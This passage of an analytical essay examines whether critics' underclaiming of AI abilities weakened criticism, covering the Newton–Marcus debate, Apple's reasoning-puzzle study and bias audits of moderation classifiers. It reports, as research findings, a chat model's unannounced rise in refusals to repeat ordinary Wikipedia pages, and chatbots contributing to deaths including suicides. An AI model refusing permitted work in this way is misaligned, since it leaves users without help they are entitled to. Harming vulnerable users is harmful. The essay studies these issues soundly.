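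This looks like Bowman's first three steps. The fourth is harder to find because AI researchers were already hostile to Dreyfus before the game. The title of Dreyfus's paper compared them to alchemists, its argument implied that much of their work would fail, and it drew on European philosophers whom few engineers had read. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, later recalled being the only person in the field willing to be seen having lunch with Dreyfus.

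AI researchers also responded to the rest of Dreyfus's argument. Seymour Papert, one of the leaders of AI research at MIT, wrote a long rebuttal in 1968, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". By the 1980s, after programs had repeatedly had trouble with common sense, some researchers had come to accept parts of the criticism. They included Terry Winograd, who had written one of MIT's most admired language programs. In a 1993 history of AI, Daniel Crevier judged that time had vindicated some of Dreyfus's comments and that researchers might have acted on them sooner if Dreyfus had been less aggressive. Crevier thus blamed Dreyfus's tone more than his loss at chess. The loss gave Dreyfus's opponents a good joke and perhaps an excuse, but they would probably have rejected his argument without it.

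Simon's error was easier to see because his prediction had a deadline. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, three decades too late. Simon's colleagues didn't seem to hold the error against him, and he and Newell shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 1975. Funders were less forgiving of the field's general optimism. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British public funding for it shrank.

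## 2022 to 2026: critics' claims and everyday use

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection could try it, whereas few people in 1967 could play Mac Hack. Within two years, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week. Bowman had worried about operators who compared a critic's claims with their own results. Ordinary readers could now do the same, at least for claims about chatbots.

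Someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes may be convinced that it isn't useless, but won't learn whether a resume screener favors men. Bowman's prediction would hold for the public only if readers stopped believing critics about screeners because the critics had been wrong about chatbots. From 2023 on, several writers warned that something like this was happening. Many of the critics replied that they had never made the false claims.

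### Warnings from fellow critics

Some of the earliest warnings came from people who shared the critics' aims. Kristian Lum, a University of Chicago researcher involved in a leading academic conference on fairness in computing, wrote in 2023 that language models posed an "existential risk" to the field's credibility. Lum said critics were pushing a "snake oil narrative" that anyone with a phone and ten minutes could disprove. Lum accepted that the models made stupid mistakes and thought critics should keep debunking particular uses. But Lum worried more about the models if they were powerful than if they were useless, and therefore saw research on their harms as more urgent.

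Alberto Romero quotes Lum at length in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore* and goes further, claiming that attacks on ChatGPT's abilities had led virtually everyone outside the field to dismiss the field's valid arguments about discrimination and regulation too. This states Bowman's hypothesis as fact, but Romero deliberately doesn't name the critics at fault and doesn't identify anyone who stopped listening to them. In a follow-up, *Have you also noticed that AI ethics people are more silent lately*, Romero suggests several reasons why the field had gone quiet, including that its members had left Twitter, but admits to being unsure which is right.

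The technologist Danilo Campos made a similar argument in December 2023 in *The average AI criticism has gotten lazy, and that's dangerous*. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes, Campos wrote that calling AI useless "destroys all credibility" with people who have found it useful, and so harms criticism of AI in general. He also worried that if critics simply dismissed the technology, OpenAI might become a monopoly far more harmful than Standard Oil.

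Molly White, best known as a critic of cryptocurrency, made a case against AI without understating its abilities in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (White, 2024). She had privately written off chatbots after getting poor results, but with practice she found them good at proofreading and small programming jobs, rather like an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. White thought that outright dismissal often weakened criticism because readers who had benefited from the tools would notice that it didn't match their experience. She still argued that the benefits were too small to justify the harms, which included heavy electricity use, low pay for data workers and more surveillance at work.

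Even this careful essay made some claims about permanent limits. White wrote that a language model "doesn't think" and could only ever produce a mashup of other people's thinking, which is hard to reconcile with the new mathematics that AI had produced by 2026. But her points about labor and surveillance don't depend on that claim.

### Newton and the skeptics

The dispute became much more intense in December 2024, when the technology journalist Casey Newton published the column *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer. Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second camp and associated the first with Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who had criticized neural networks for decades.

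Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users as evidence that AI was real, along with uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He also pointed out that GPT-4 could answer the prompts Marcus had used to show the failings of earlier models. Marcus replied by email that developers often train new models on the exact examples critics publish, and that the models still fail on slight variations of those examples.

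Newton thought the skeptics were missing harms themselves because they paid too much attention to what AI couldn't do. He didn't argue that their false claims had led people to ignore their reports of harm. His concern is closer to the "loss of insight" that Bowman mentioned only briefly. As an example, Newton cited Amazon's security chief, who said attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months, though those figures don't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

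In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that Newton had misrepresented him. Marcus expected human-level AI to arrive eventually, thought language models would remain useful as one tool among many, and had never said that AI was fake. Newton had conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but still used him as the main example of that view. Marcus also argued that a stupid system can be dangerous, since people can use a program with no grasp of facts to produce propaganda, and he listed discrimination in employment, insurance and housing among AI's existing harms.

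Edward Ongweso (2024) objected in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* that counting users reveals little about a product's harms, its finances or why companies offer it. Benjamin Riley, an education writer, sorted skeptics into about nine groups in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* and found only one that came close to Newton's description. Riley wrote that Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru "absolutely do not believe that AI is fake" and that they consider it powerful and dangerous. When Riley asked Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named the journalist Ed Zitron and a blog called Pivot to AI. Zitron, at least, seems a fair choice, since Kelsey Piper, in a passage that appears in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, describes him as doubting that AI has any uses.

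Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, granted in his reply, *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, that skeptics had kept moving from one thing AI couldn't do to the next without admitting how fast it was improving. But he thought that reporters who assume a product works can miss the most important problem with it. The New York Times asked about privacy when it covered the gunshot detector ShotSpotter in 2012, and in 2024 it reported an audit's finding that the system wasted police officers' time. Raji and colleagues had called the mistake of assuming that a product works the "functionality assumption."

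Marcus's most important forecast in the exchange has held up poorly. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* he argued that progress had slowed since 2022, citing a new Google model that scored 35.1 on one benchmark where the previous version scored 34.3. But the philosopher Dan Williams reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the length of software task the best models can complete half the time has doubled every three or four months since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. Marcus's policy advice did not depend on his being right, though. He wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about the slowdown was reason enough to start regulating AI immediately.

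### Apple's puzzles

Six months later, researchers at Apple published a technical paper that many skeptics welcomed. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Models may have seen published math tests during training, so the researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder a piece at a time:

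- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding or jumping. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
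- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, along with OpenAI's o3-mini, on puzzles, running each model 25 times at each level of difficulty. Software checked every move. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Even when given the method for solving Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

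Lawsen (2025) replied to Apple's paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen was plainly right in one objection, that Apple's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible to solve because the boat held only three people. A model that correctly said so would still have scored zero.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later retest, gives the general rule that *n* pairs can cross in a boat that holds *k* only if *k* is at least 4 or *n* is at most 2*k* − 1. By that rule, three pairs can cross in a boat that holds two, and the solution takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that version too, making an error after about four moves. The objection therefore discredits the results on larger River Crossing puzzles, but not the failure on this small, solvable one.

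Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Lawsen estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Apple had allowed 64,000 tokens. The last column of the table is a separate, hypothetical calculation of how often a model would produce a flawless list if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

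| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | less than 0.1% |

The limit makes 13 disks impossible, but most models had collapsed before nine. Lawsen noticed this and argued that the models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some unfinished lists, but not illegal moves partway through a list.

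Small slips could account for part of the collapse, because they add up over a long list of moves even when a model has the right method, but they don't fully explain Apple's results. Claude solved nearly every five-disk puzzle, so if its rate of slips had stayed steady, it should still have scored well with eight disks. It also went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten.

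Lawsen then asked four models to write a short program to solve Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been in Apple's study, and the models may have been reproducing a memorized solution, since many textbooks include programs for the puzzle. Marcus, who defended the Apple paper, replied to the point about output limits that the 255 moves needed for eight disks fit easily within them. The retest partly supported both sides. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions, but they still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give their moves in stages.

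Later systems got past the specific failure. In November 2025, a team at Cognizant, a technology company, used an ordinary language model to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The team supplied the method, asked for one move at a time, and had several copies of the model vote on each move. This shows that engineers could work around the weakness, but not that a model could find the method or carry it out in one long answer.

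The paper's broader suggestion of a "fundamental" barrier has held up less well. In July 2025, a month after the paper came out, AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The Apple paper nearly satisfies Bowman's rule for reporting failures. It named its models, which were only months old, and it hadn't chosen the puzzles to trick them. The problem was generalizing from four puzzles to all reasoning, even though the paper itself called the puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". In 2025 the paper was good evidence that models make mistakes in long, exact procedures, but people who cited it to show that AI can't reason were soon in the same position as those who had cited Jia and Liang in 2020.

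### Forecasts that were too low, and some that were too high

Marcus was not alone in expecting too little. Williams cites a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which superforecasters, people with an established record of accurate prediction, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching that gold-medal score by 2025. Williams thinks Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects very rapid progress, came much closer in a 2021 scenario that described the next five years of AI. There was also little sign in 2026 of the slowdown some had expected. AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software and, before the Riemann proof, solved another $1 million Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

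AI's promoters overstated its abilities. Karpf recalled them saying that hallucinations, the false statements chatbots make up, were a minor problem that developers would soon solve. Some older forecasts he listed were further off. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years, and Elon Musk had been promising fully self-driving cars for over a decade. Karpf suspected that such people would get full credit if their predictions came true late, much as Herbert Simon's colleagues had forgiven him for his chess prediction. He wanted critics to be least forgiving of wrong predictions from the most powerful people, since a promise from Musk can draw investment or block a rival public project.

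Skeptics also got some important things right. Marcus warned in 2022 that chatbots would contribute to deaths, including suicides, and says such cases began in 2023. He admits he was wrong about how soon AI would solve Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles on which BERT had failed. Anyone who ignored his warning because of that mistake would have missed a real danger.

### Next-word prediction and the term "AI"

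Two later essays attacked skeptics for misleading the public. Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, describes three kinds of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it is merely a stochastic parrot, and that it won't have much economic effect. The first is underclaiming when it contradicts what the systems can do. One of Mounk's examples is a New Yorker essay whose author called AI "gross" and admitted to never having used ChatGPT. The third isn't necessarily underclaiming, because an economist can accept everything AI can do and still expect companies to adopt it slowly. Mounk himself makes that point about medicine.

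Mounk also overclaims when he writes that chatbots "vastly outperform Deep Blue". This was wrong about chess, because the general-purpose chatbots of the time still sometimes made illegal moves.

The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) criticizes an example of the second kind of denial, a June 2025 Atlantic article that said language models write by making statistical guesses about the next word. The essay tests this description by giving two kinds of model the same question. GPT-2, which developers had trained only to predict text, responded to "who was the president in 1880" by continuing the sentence with invented history. Modern chatbots answer the question because developers train them further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automated checks rate highly.

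The essay goes too far in calling the Atlantic's description false. As one reader pointed out in the comments, a chatbot still produces its answer by predicting one token after another, and the extra training changes which tokens it predicts. But readers can't learn from the description what a chatbot can do. Bender and Koller's argument about meaning applied only to systems trained purely to predict text, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot with the extra training understands.

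Bender's more basic objection to the whole debate is that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. A statement on Voices of VR, a podcast site, likewise says that "no coherent set of technologies" corresponds to the phrase, and that people use the idea of AI to hide human labor and avoid responsibility for decisions.

This is good advice for anyone reporting a harm. A moderation classifier, a resume scorer and a chatbot can work quite differently, and naming the particular system gives readers less reason to judge the report by their experience with ChatGPT. Marcus had complained that Newton blurred the same distinction by counting specialized medical and scientific tools in favor of chatbots. The objection is less useful for judging what the tools can do. An employer who buys a resume screener still needs to know how well it works, whatever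 the vendor calls it.

Other critics thought AI's defenders were the ones leaving out important problems. Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* (2026) responded to an essay in which Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, described giving a model a programming job, leaving for four hours and coming back to finished work. Techdirt accepted that the essay was worth reading but said it lacked serious discussion of pollution from data centers, the use of AI to weaken unions, and the political ties of the people selling it. Shumer could be right about programming and still owe readers a discussion of these problems.

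By November 2026 Williams was trying to define a kind of skepticism that could remain credible as AI rapidly improved. He argues that a responsible skeptic doesn't call current systems parrots, deny abilities they already have or confidently predict that progress is about to stop. They can still doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help, or that it will transform the economy within a few years. Williams leans toward this position, but he thinks its best arguments are about speed and scale, and that the people predicting superintelligence are right about the direction. He is writing about the future of AI rather than bias in current tools, but a critic of a resume screener can likewise acknowledge what it does well.

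### Whether readers stopped listening

Lum, Romero, Campos and White all thought that false claims about AI's abilities would damage other criticism of AI. They argued from their own experience and from what they expected readers to think. None presented data on how readers responded to a report of harm after catching its author in a false claim.

The exchange between Newton and Marcus is a small counterexample to Bowman's fear that operators who rejected critics' claims about capabilities would also reject their claims about harms. Newton thought Marcus had repeatedly underestimated language models, and Karpf understood him to find skeptics hard to take seriously. Yet in the same column Newton agreed with Marcus that AI needed its own regulator and that nobody could guarantee a system wouldn't be "toxic or biased".

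A reader of the Techdirt article behaved more as Bowman would expect. The reader supported criticism of AI, but the first source they opened didn't quite match what the article said about it, so they grew suspicious and checked other claims instead of dismissing them. They found that Techdirt had cited a study of emissions in 2030 as if it described the present. The article had also accused the New York Times of waiting until its 38th paragraph to explain why people disliked AI, when earlier paragraphs had covered polls, copyright lawsuits and unwanted AI features. These errors were about harm and press coverage, not about what AI could do.

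Broader trends don't show whether underclaiming weakened the case against AI. The technologist Anil Dash, quoted in Willison (2025), agreed with nearly every common criticism of AI but thought that scathing attacks had done nothing to slow its adoption. Dash also noted that companies were building AI into products by default, which would raise its use even if everyone trusted the critics. People can also use a chatbot while believing that it does harm. An AI company leader quoted in Willison (2026) accepted that the public had a negative view of AI and blamed decades of distrust of companies and governments. Even if underclaiming had badly damaged the case against AI, it hadn't made the public view the technology favorably.

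Some critics suspected that they would have been dismissed no matter how accurate they were. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, another reply to Newton, says that the technology industry and its supporters often shut critics out until the harms are too obvious to ignore, and that some critics' careers are severely damaged. If so, a false claim gives a company an excuse to ignore someone it would have ignored anyway.

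## Content moderation, 2018 to 2026

Although anyone can try a chatbot, few people outside a platform can see what its moderation tools remove. Researchers have therefore tested classifiers they trained themselves, models that anyone can download, and services that companies offer to other websites. Some of the earliest evidence of bias came from a company that made such a service.

### Identity terms and African American English

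Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company, built Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Its customers include the New York Times. Slides about Jigsaw's work, posted on Data Council's site, show that "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 out of 1 for toxicity, and a plain definition of a Muslim scored 0.46.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Jigsaw's own researchers, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), traced such scores to unbalanced training data. Many of the comments that mentioned gay people were abusive, so the program learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless examples from Wikipedia articles to the original 127,820 comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced finer measures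 of bias and a large test set of real comments.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a bias that didn't depend on naming a group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, they studied African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people use. They trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labeled, then compared its mistakes on tweets in that dialect with those on tweets in the English more typical of white users.

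| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Inoffensive tweets wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English, even though it treated that dialect worse. The figures imply that crowdworkers had labeled at least 87% of the test tweets in that dialect offensive, so a program that called nearly all of them offensive would usually match the labels. An operator who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served Black users better.

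The labels were part of the problem. The dataset's creators had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech list, and crowdworkers then judged each tweet without knowing anything about its author. Sap and colleagues tested whether this mattered by collecting new labels for 1,351 tweets from crowdworkers, about three-quarters of whom were white. With no extra information, the workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. That fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race.

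A classifier trained on such labels also learns the crowdworkers' misreadings. The test counts those misreadings as correct when the classifier repeats them, so the 46.3% may be too low.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern across five datasets. One of their classifiers called 17% of tweets by likely Black users offensive, against 6.5% of tweets by likely white users. Part of the gap could reflect how often each group used certain words, so they also compared tweets that contained the same word. The gap usually shrank but didn't disappear.

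Davidson and colleagues used simple word-counting classifiers and warned about what would happen if platforms deployed tools trained on this data. They didn't test the tools that Facebook or Twitter ran. Sap and colleagues did test Perspective, which rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though speakers of the dialect would understand both sentences to mean the same thing.

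### Audits of commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of products that websites could buy or use. It tested five services with five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives results for two of its four datasets, Civil Comments (long online comments) and HateXplain (short, mostly explicit posts).

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Harmful comments missed | Harmless short posts flagged | Harmful short posts missed |
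|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Error rates varied so much between services that no single figure describes "AI moderation." Google's service flagged harmless comments almost eighteen times as often as Perspective did, although Perspective may have had an advantage because its developer, Jigsaw, had published the collection of comments used in the test. Every service did much worse on harmless short posts.

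Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of identity terms by swapping one group's name for another's and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores most, with "gay" raising them by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latino people often lowered them slightly. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. The training data helps explain the pattern. In the short-post dataset, people had labeled 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups as hate speech.

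The services also missed a lot of hate that avoided slurs. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection. But given one hateful and one harmless statement picked at random, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. It could often tell them apart, but many hateful statements still scored below the cut-off. A critic who said Perspective couldn't recognize veiled hate would have blamed the model for a problem that users of the service could partly fix by changing the cut-off.

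Errors in test labels can also make a moderation tool look worse than it is. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of 0.77 for OpenAI's moderator and 0.74 for Meta's Llama Guard on a collection of human-labeled posts. One post, "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child", was labeled unsafe. Both moderators classified it as safe, and the benchmark counted both as wrong.

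### Language-model moderators

Moderation judgments still vary when language models make them. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven leading systems on statements about 125 groups and found systematic differences in what they classified as hate speech. A summary by the Annenberg School for Communication gives the example of a sentence that uses a slur but calls the group "great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the friendly sentiment.

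The same system can also change from month to month. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave 3,121 Wikipedia pages to several models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's moderation service stayed the same between announced updates, but its chat models changed. GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks, without an announcement. Refusing to repeat a page is different from removing a post from a platform, and length was the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals. Still, an undated audit may describe behavior that the model no longer shows.

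In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how systems handle slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed as terms of pride or affection. They used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community judged each post. The systems were four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, four models built for moderation, and Perspective as a baseline.

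The systems agreed poorly with the community's judgment. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and they did worst on the n-word. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems were more accurate than that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

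Definitions helped less than those two results suggest. When ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, was given a statement that reclaimed slurs were allowed, its score improved more than any other system's. But it had mostly become more lenient toward all slurs, including hateful ones.

A vendor could fairly point out that the audit's sample was small, that WildGuard's makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, and that GPT-4o was more than two years old. Chance and Chang chose systems that websites were adopting as Perspective shut down, so the results matter to those websites, but they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

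Community knowledge may help more than a definition. For *Mod-Guide* (2026), Das, Alam and colleagues asked 22 Hindu and Chakma people in Bangladesh to collect 132 insensitive statements and explain why each one hurt. GPT-4's feedback on such statements became more accurate when it could look up those explanations. The study was small and examined written feedback rather than removals.

### What still holds from the early findings

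Identity-term bias persists, but it seems to have shrunk in Perspective, whose makers first worked on it. In a sample of wrongly flagged posts examined by Hartmann and colleagues, neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% of Perspective's mistakes and between 15% and 27% of the other services'. These figures are shares of mistakes, not false positive rates, and Perspective still made errors on reclaimed slurs.

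There is less evidence on dialect bias than the many citations to Sap and colleagues might suggest. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used older model, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Average scores don't show how many posts would be removed, because that depends on the cut-off. Classifiers trained on labels from GPT-4 and Llama 3 have also flagged African American English more often, so using language models instead of crowdworkers to label data doesn't remove the problem.

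Some dialect comparisons exaggerate the gap. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines a dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with "translations" into standard English. The translators had often made the tweets more formal and removed swear words, so a model might react to the swearing instead of the dialect. Sap and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues avoided this flaw by comparing separate sets of real tweets. Even so, the 46.3% figure should not be used to describe moderation in 2026.

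Comparing languages shows most clearly how the problem has changed form. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current language-model moderators, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful posts from similar harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew as the systems improved.

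### How platforms presented their tools

For years Facebook's preferred measure of its hate speech tools was the share of removed posts that software had found before any user complained. By 2021 that share had risen from about 24% to 97%. It doesn't show how many hateful posts stayed up or how many acceptable posts the software took down, so it isn't a measure of accuracy, though it sounds like one.

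In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook estimates that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, rejected the newspaper's conclusion that the technology was inadequate. He argued that removals were the wrong measure because Facebook also showed suspect posts to fewer people, and he said hate speech made up about 0.05% of views. Facebook did defend its tools in this case, but the estimates came from its own staff, and the dispute was about missed hate speech, not about bias against some users.

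Facebook also resisted a finding of bias. NBC News reported in July 2020 that company researchers had studied proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. They found that users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely than apparently white users to lose their accounts under the rules. According to employees, managers told the researchers to stop such work and not to share the results. Facebook didn't deny telling some researchers to stop, but said their method was flawed, which nobody outside the company could check because the data belonged to Facebook.

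Later that year, after civil rights groups organized an advertising boycott, Facebook refocused its systems on the hate speech it considered most harmful, including slurs against Black people. The Washington Post reported that the software would give lower priority to insults aimed at white people, men and Americans. The change was partly a response to the boycott's organizers, who wanted more hate speech removed, a different complaint from the one Sap and colleagues had made.

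### Meta's change of policy in 2025

On January 7, 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would moderate much less. It ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender. Software would keep searching for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, but for lesser violations Meta would generally wait for a user's report. It would also raise the confidence cut-off for removing a post.

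Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, cited wrongful removals as a main reason. He estimated that one or two in ten removals might have been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would catch "less bad stuff" but also make fewer wrongful removals. He also complained of pressure from governments and the press to censor more, and described the recent US elections as a "cultural tipping point" toward free speech.

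Meta had publicly accepted the charge that its tools made many mistakes. It did not break those mistakes down by race, dialect or language, or present the change as a response to research on bias. The new rules also allowed users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. A higher cut-off for removing posts might spare some harmless posts by gay users, but those users also lost protection from abuse.

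Meta reported in May 2025 that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half in one quarter. Bullying content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent content also rose slightly. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticized the January changes as hasty and asked Meta to assess their effect on human rights. For mid-2026, Meta reported that eight or nine of every hundred removals were wrongful, which is close to the low end of Kaplan's estimate.

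### Whether underclaiming explains these responses

None of these disputes is a documented case of a platform rejecting a bias finding because critics had understated its tool's abilities. The Instagram case comes closest to a rejected finding, but the researchers were employees who had measured a gap, and Facebook objected to how they had estimated race. In the 2021 dispute, Facebook defended its tools' abilities, but it wasn't responding to a report of bias.

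This is weak evidence against Bowman. Companies seldom publish their reasons for ignoring a paper, and a manager who stopped reading academic critics would leave no trace. The best-known bias papers also reported measured disparities without claiming the tools were useless, so they are a poor test of what happens when a critic exaggerates.

Other explanations have more direct support. Political pressure fits the timing of Meta's 2025 change, which came two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and when a reporter asked whether the changes were a response to such threats, Trump said, "Probably." Political pressure is a weaker explanation for why Jigsaw fixed its training data in 2018 or why tools still do badly in some languages.

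Cost better explains why moderation is weaker in some languages. Native speakers have to write and label good training examples, and a platform earns less from a small language community than from English speakers. Large models are also too expensive to run on most posts, as Kath and colleagues note, so cruder tools make most of the first decisions. A platform may fully accept a finding of bias and still decide that fixing it isn't worth the money.

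Scale makes wrongful removals easy to tolerate. Kaplan said that Meta removed millions of items a day, but that this was less than 1% of what people posted. If a tenth of the removals were wrong, Meta would be making hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day, but managers would see an error rate of less than one post in a thousand, even if one group bore most of the mistakes.

Outsiders can't settle the argument because the data is closed. They can show that Google's public service or an open model is biased, but a platform can reply, perhaps correctly, that it uses something else. Hartmann and colleagues could not examine the inner workings of the services they tested, and most of the companies didn't even disclose the type of model they used.

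### "AI cannot understand context"

Even the moderation tools of 2021 could handle some kinds of context. Critics of moderation often say that AI cannot understand context, and the tools' errors on reclaimed slurs give that complaint a real basis. Sabadin and colleagues describe HateCheck, a 2021 test that paired hateful and harmless sentences containing the same offensive word. Four models correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs, but they almost never mistook harmless swearing, such as an enthusiastic "great fucking idea", for hate.

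A platform could answer a general complaint about its moderation tool by producing a thousand swear words that the tool had read correctly. Engineers also cannot tell from such a complaint whether to collect more examples, change the cut-off or send certain posts to a human reviewer.

Hartmann and colleagues' results support a much sharper criticism. In 2024 Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless. It therefore flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones, or 92%, while it flagged 39% of the harmless statements in the whole collection. Google could object that a machine wrote part of the collection, or show that a newer version of the service does better, but either reply would require it to run the test.

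Critics should report the miss rate as well as the false positive rate. Sabadin and colleagues found that when researchers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated, because a tool that detects almost nothing in a language will also flag very little of it by mistake.

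## Resume screening, 2018 to 2026

Outsiders have had even less access to hiring software than to moderation tools. The best-known report of bias in a resume screener came from people close to the project that built it. Most later evidence comes from researchers who gave resumes to general-purpose language models.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

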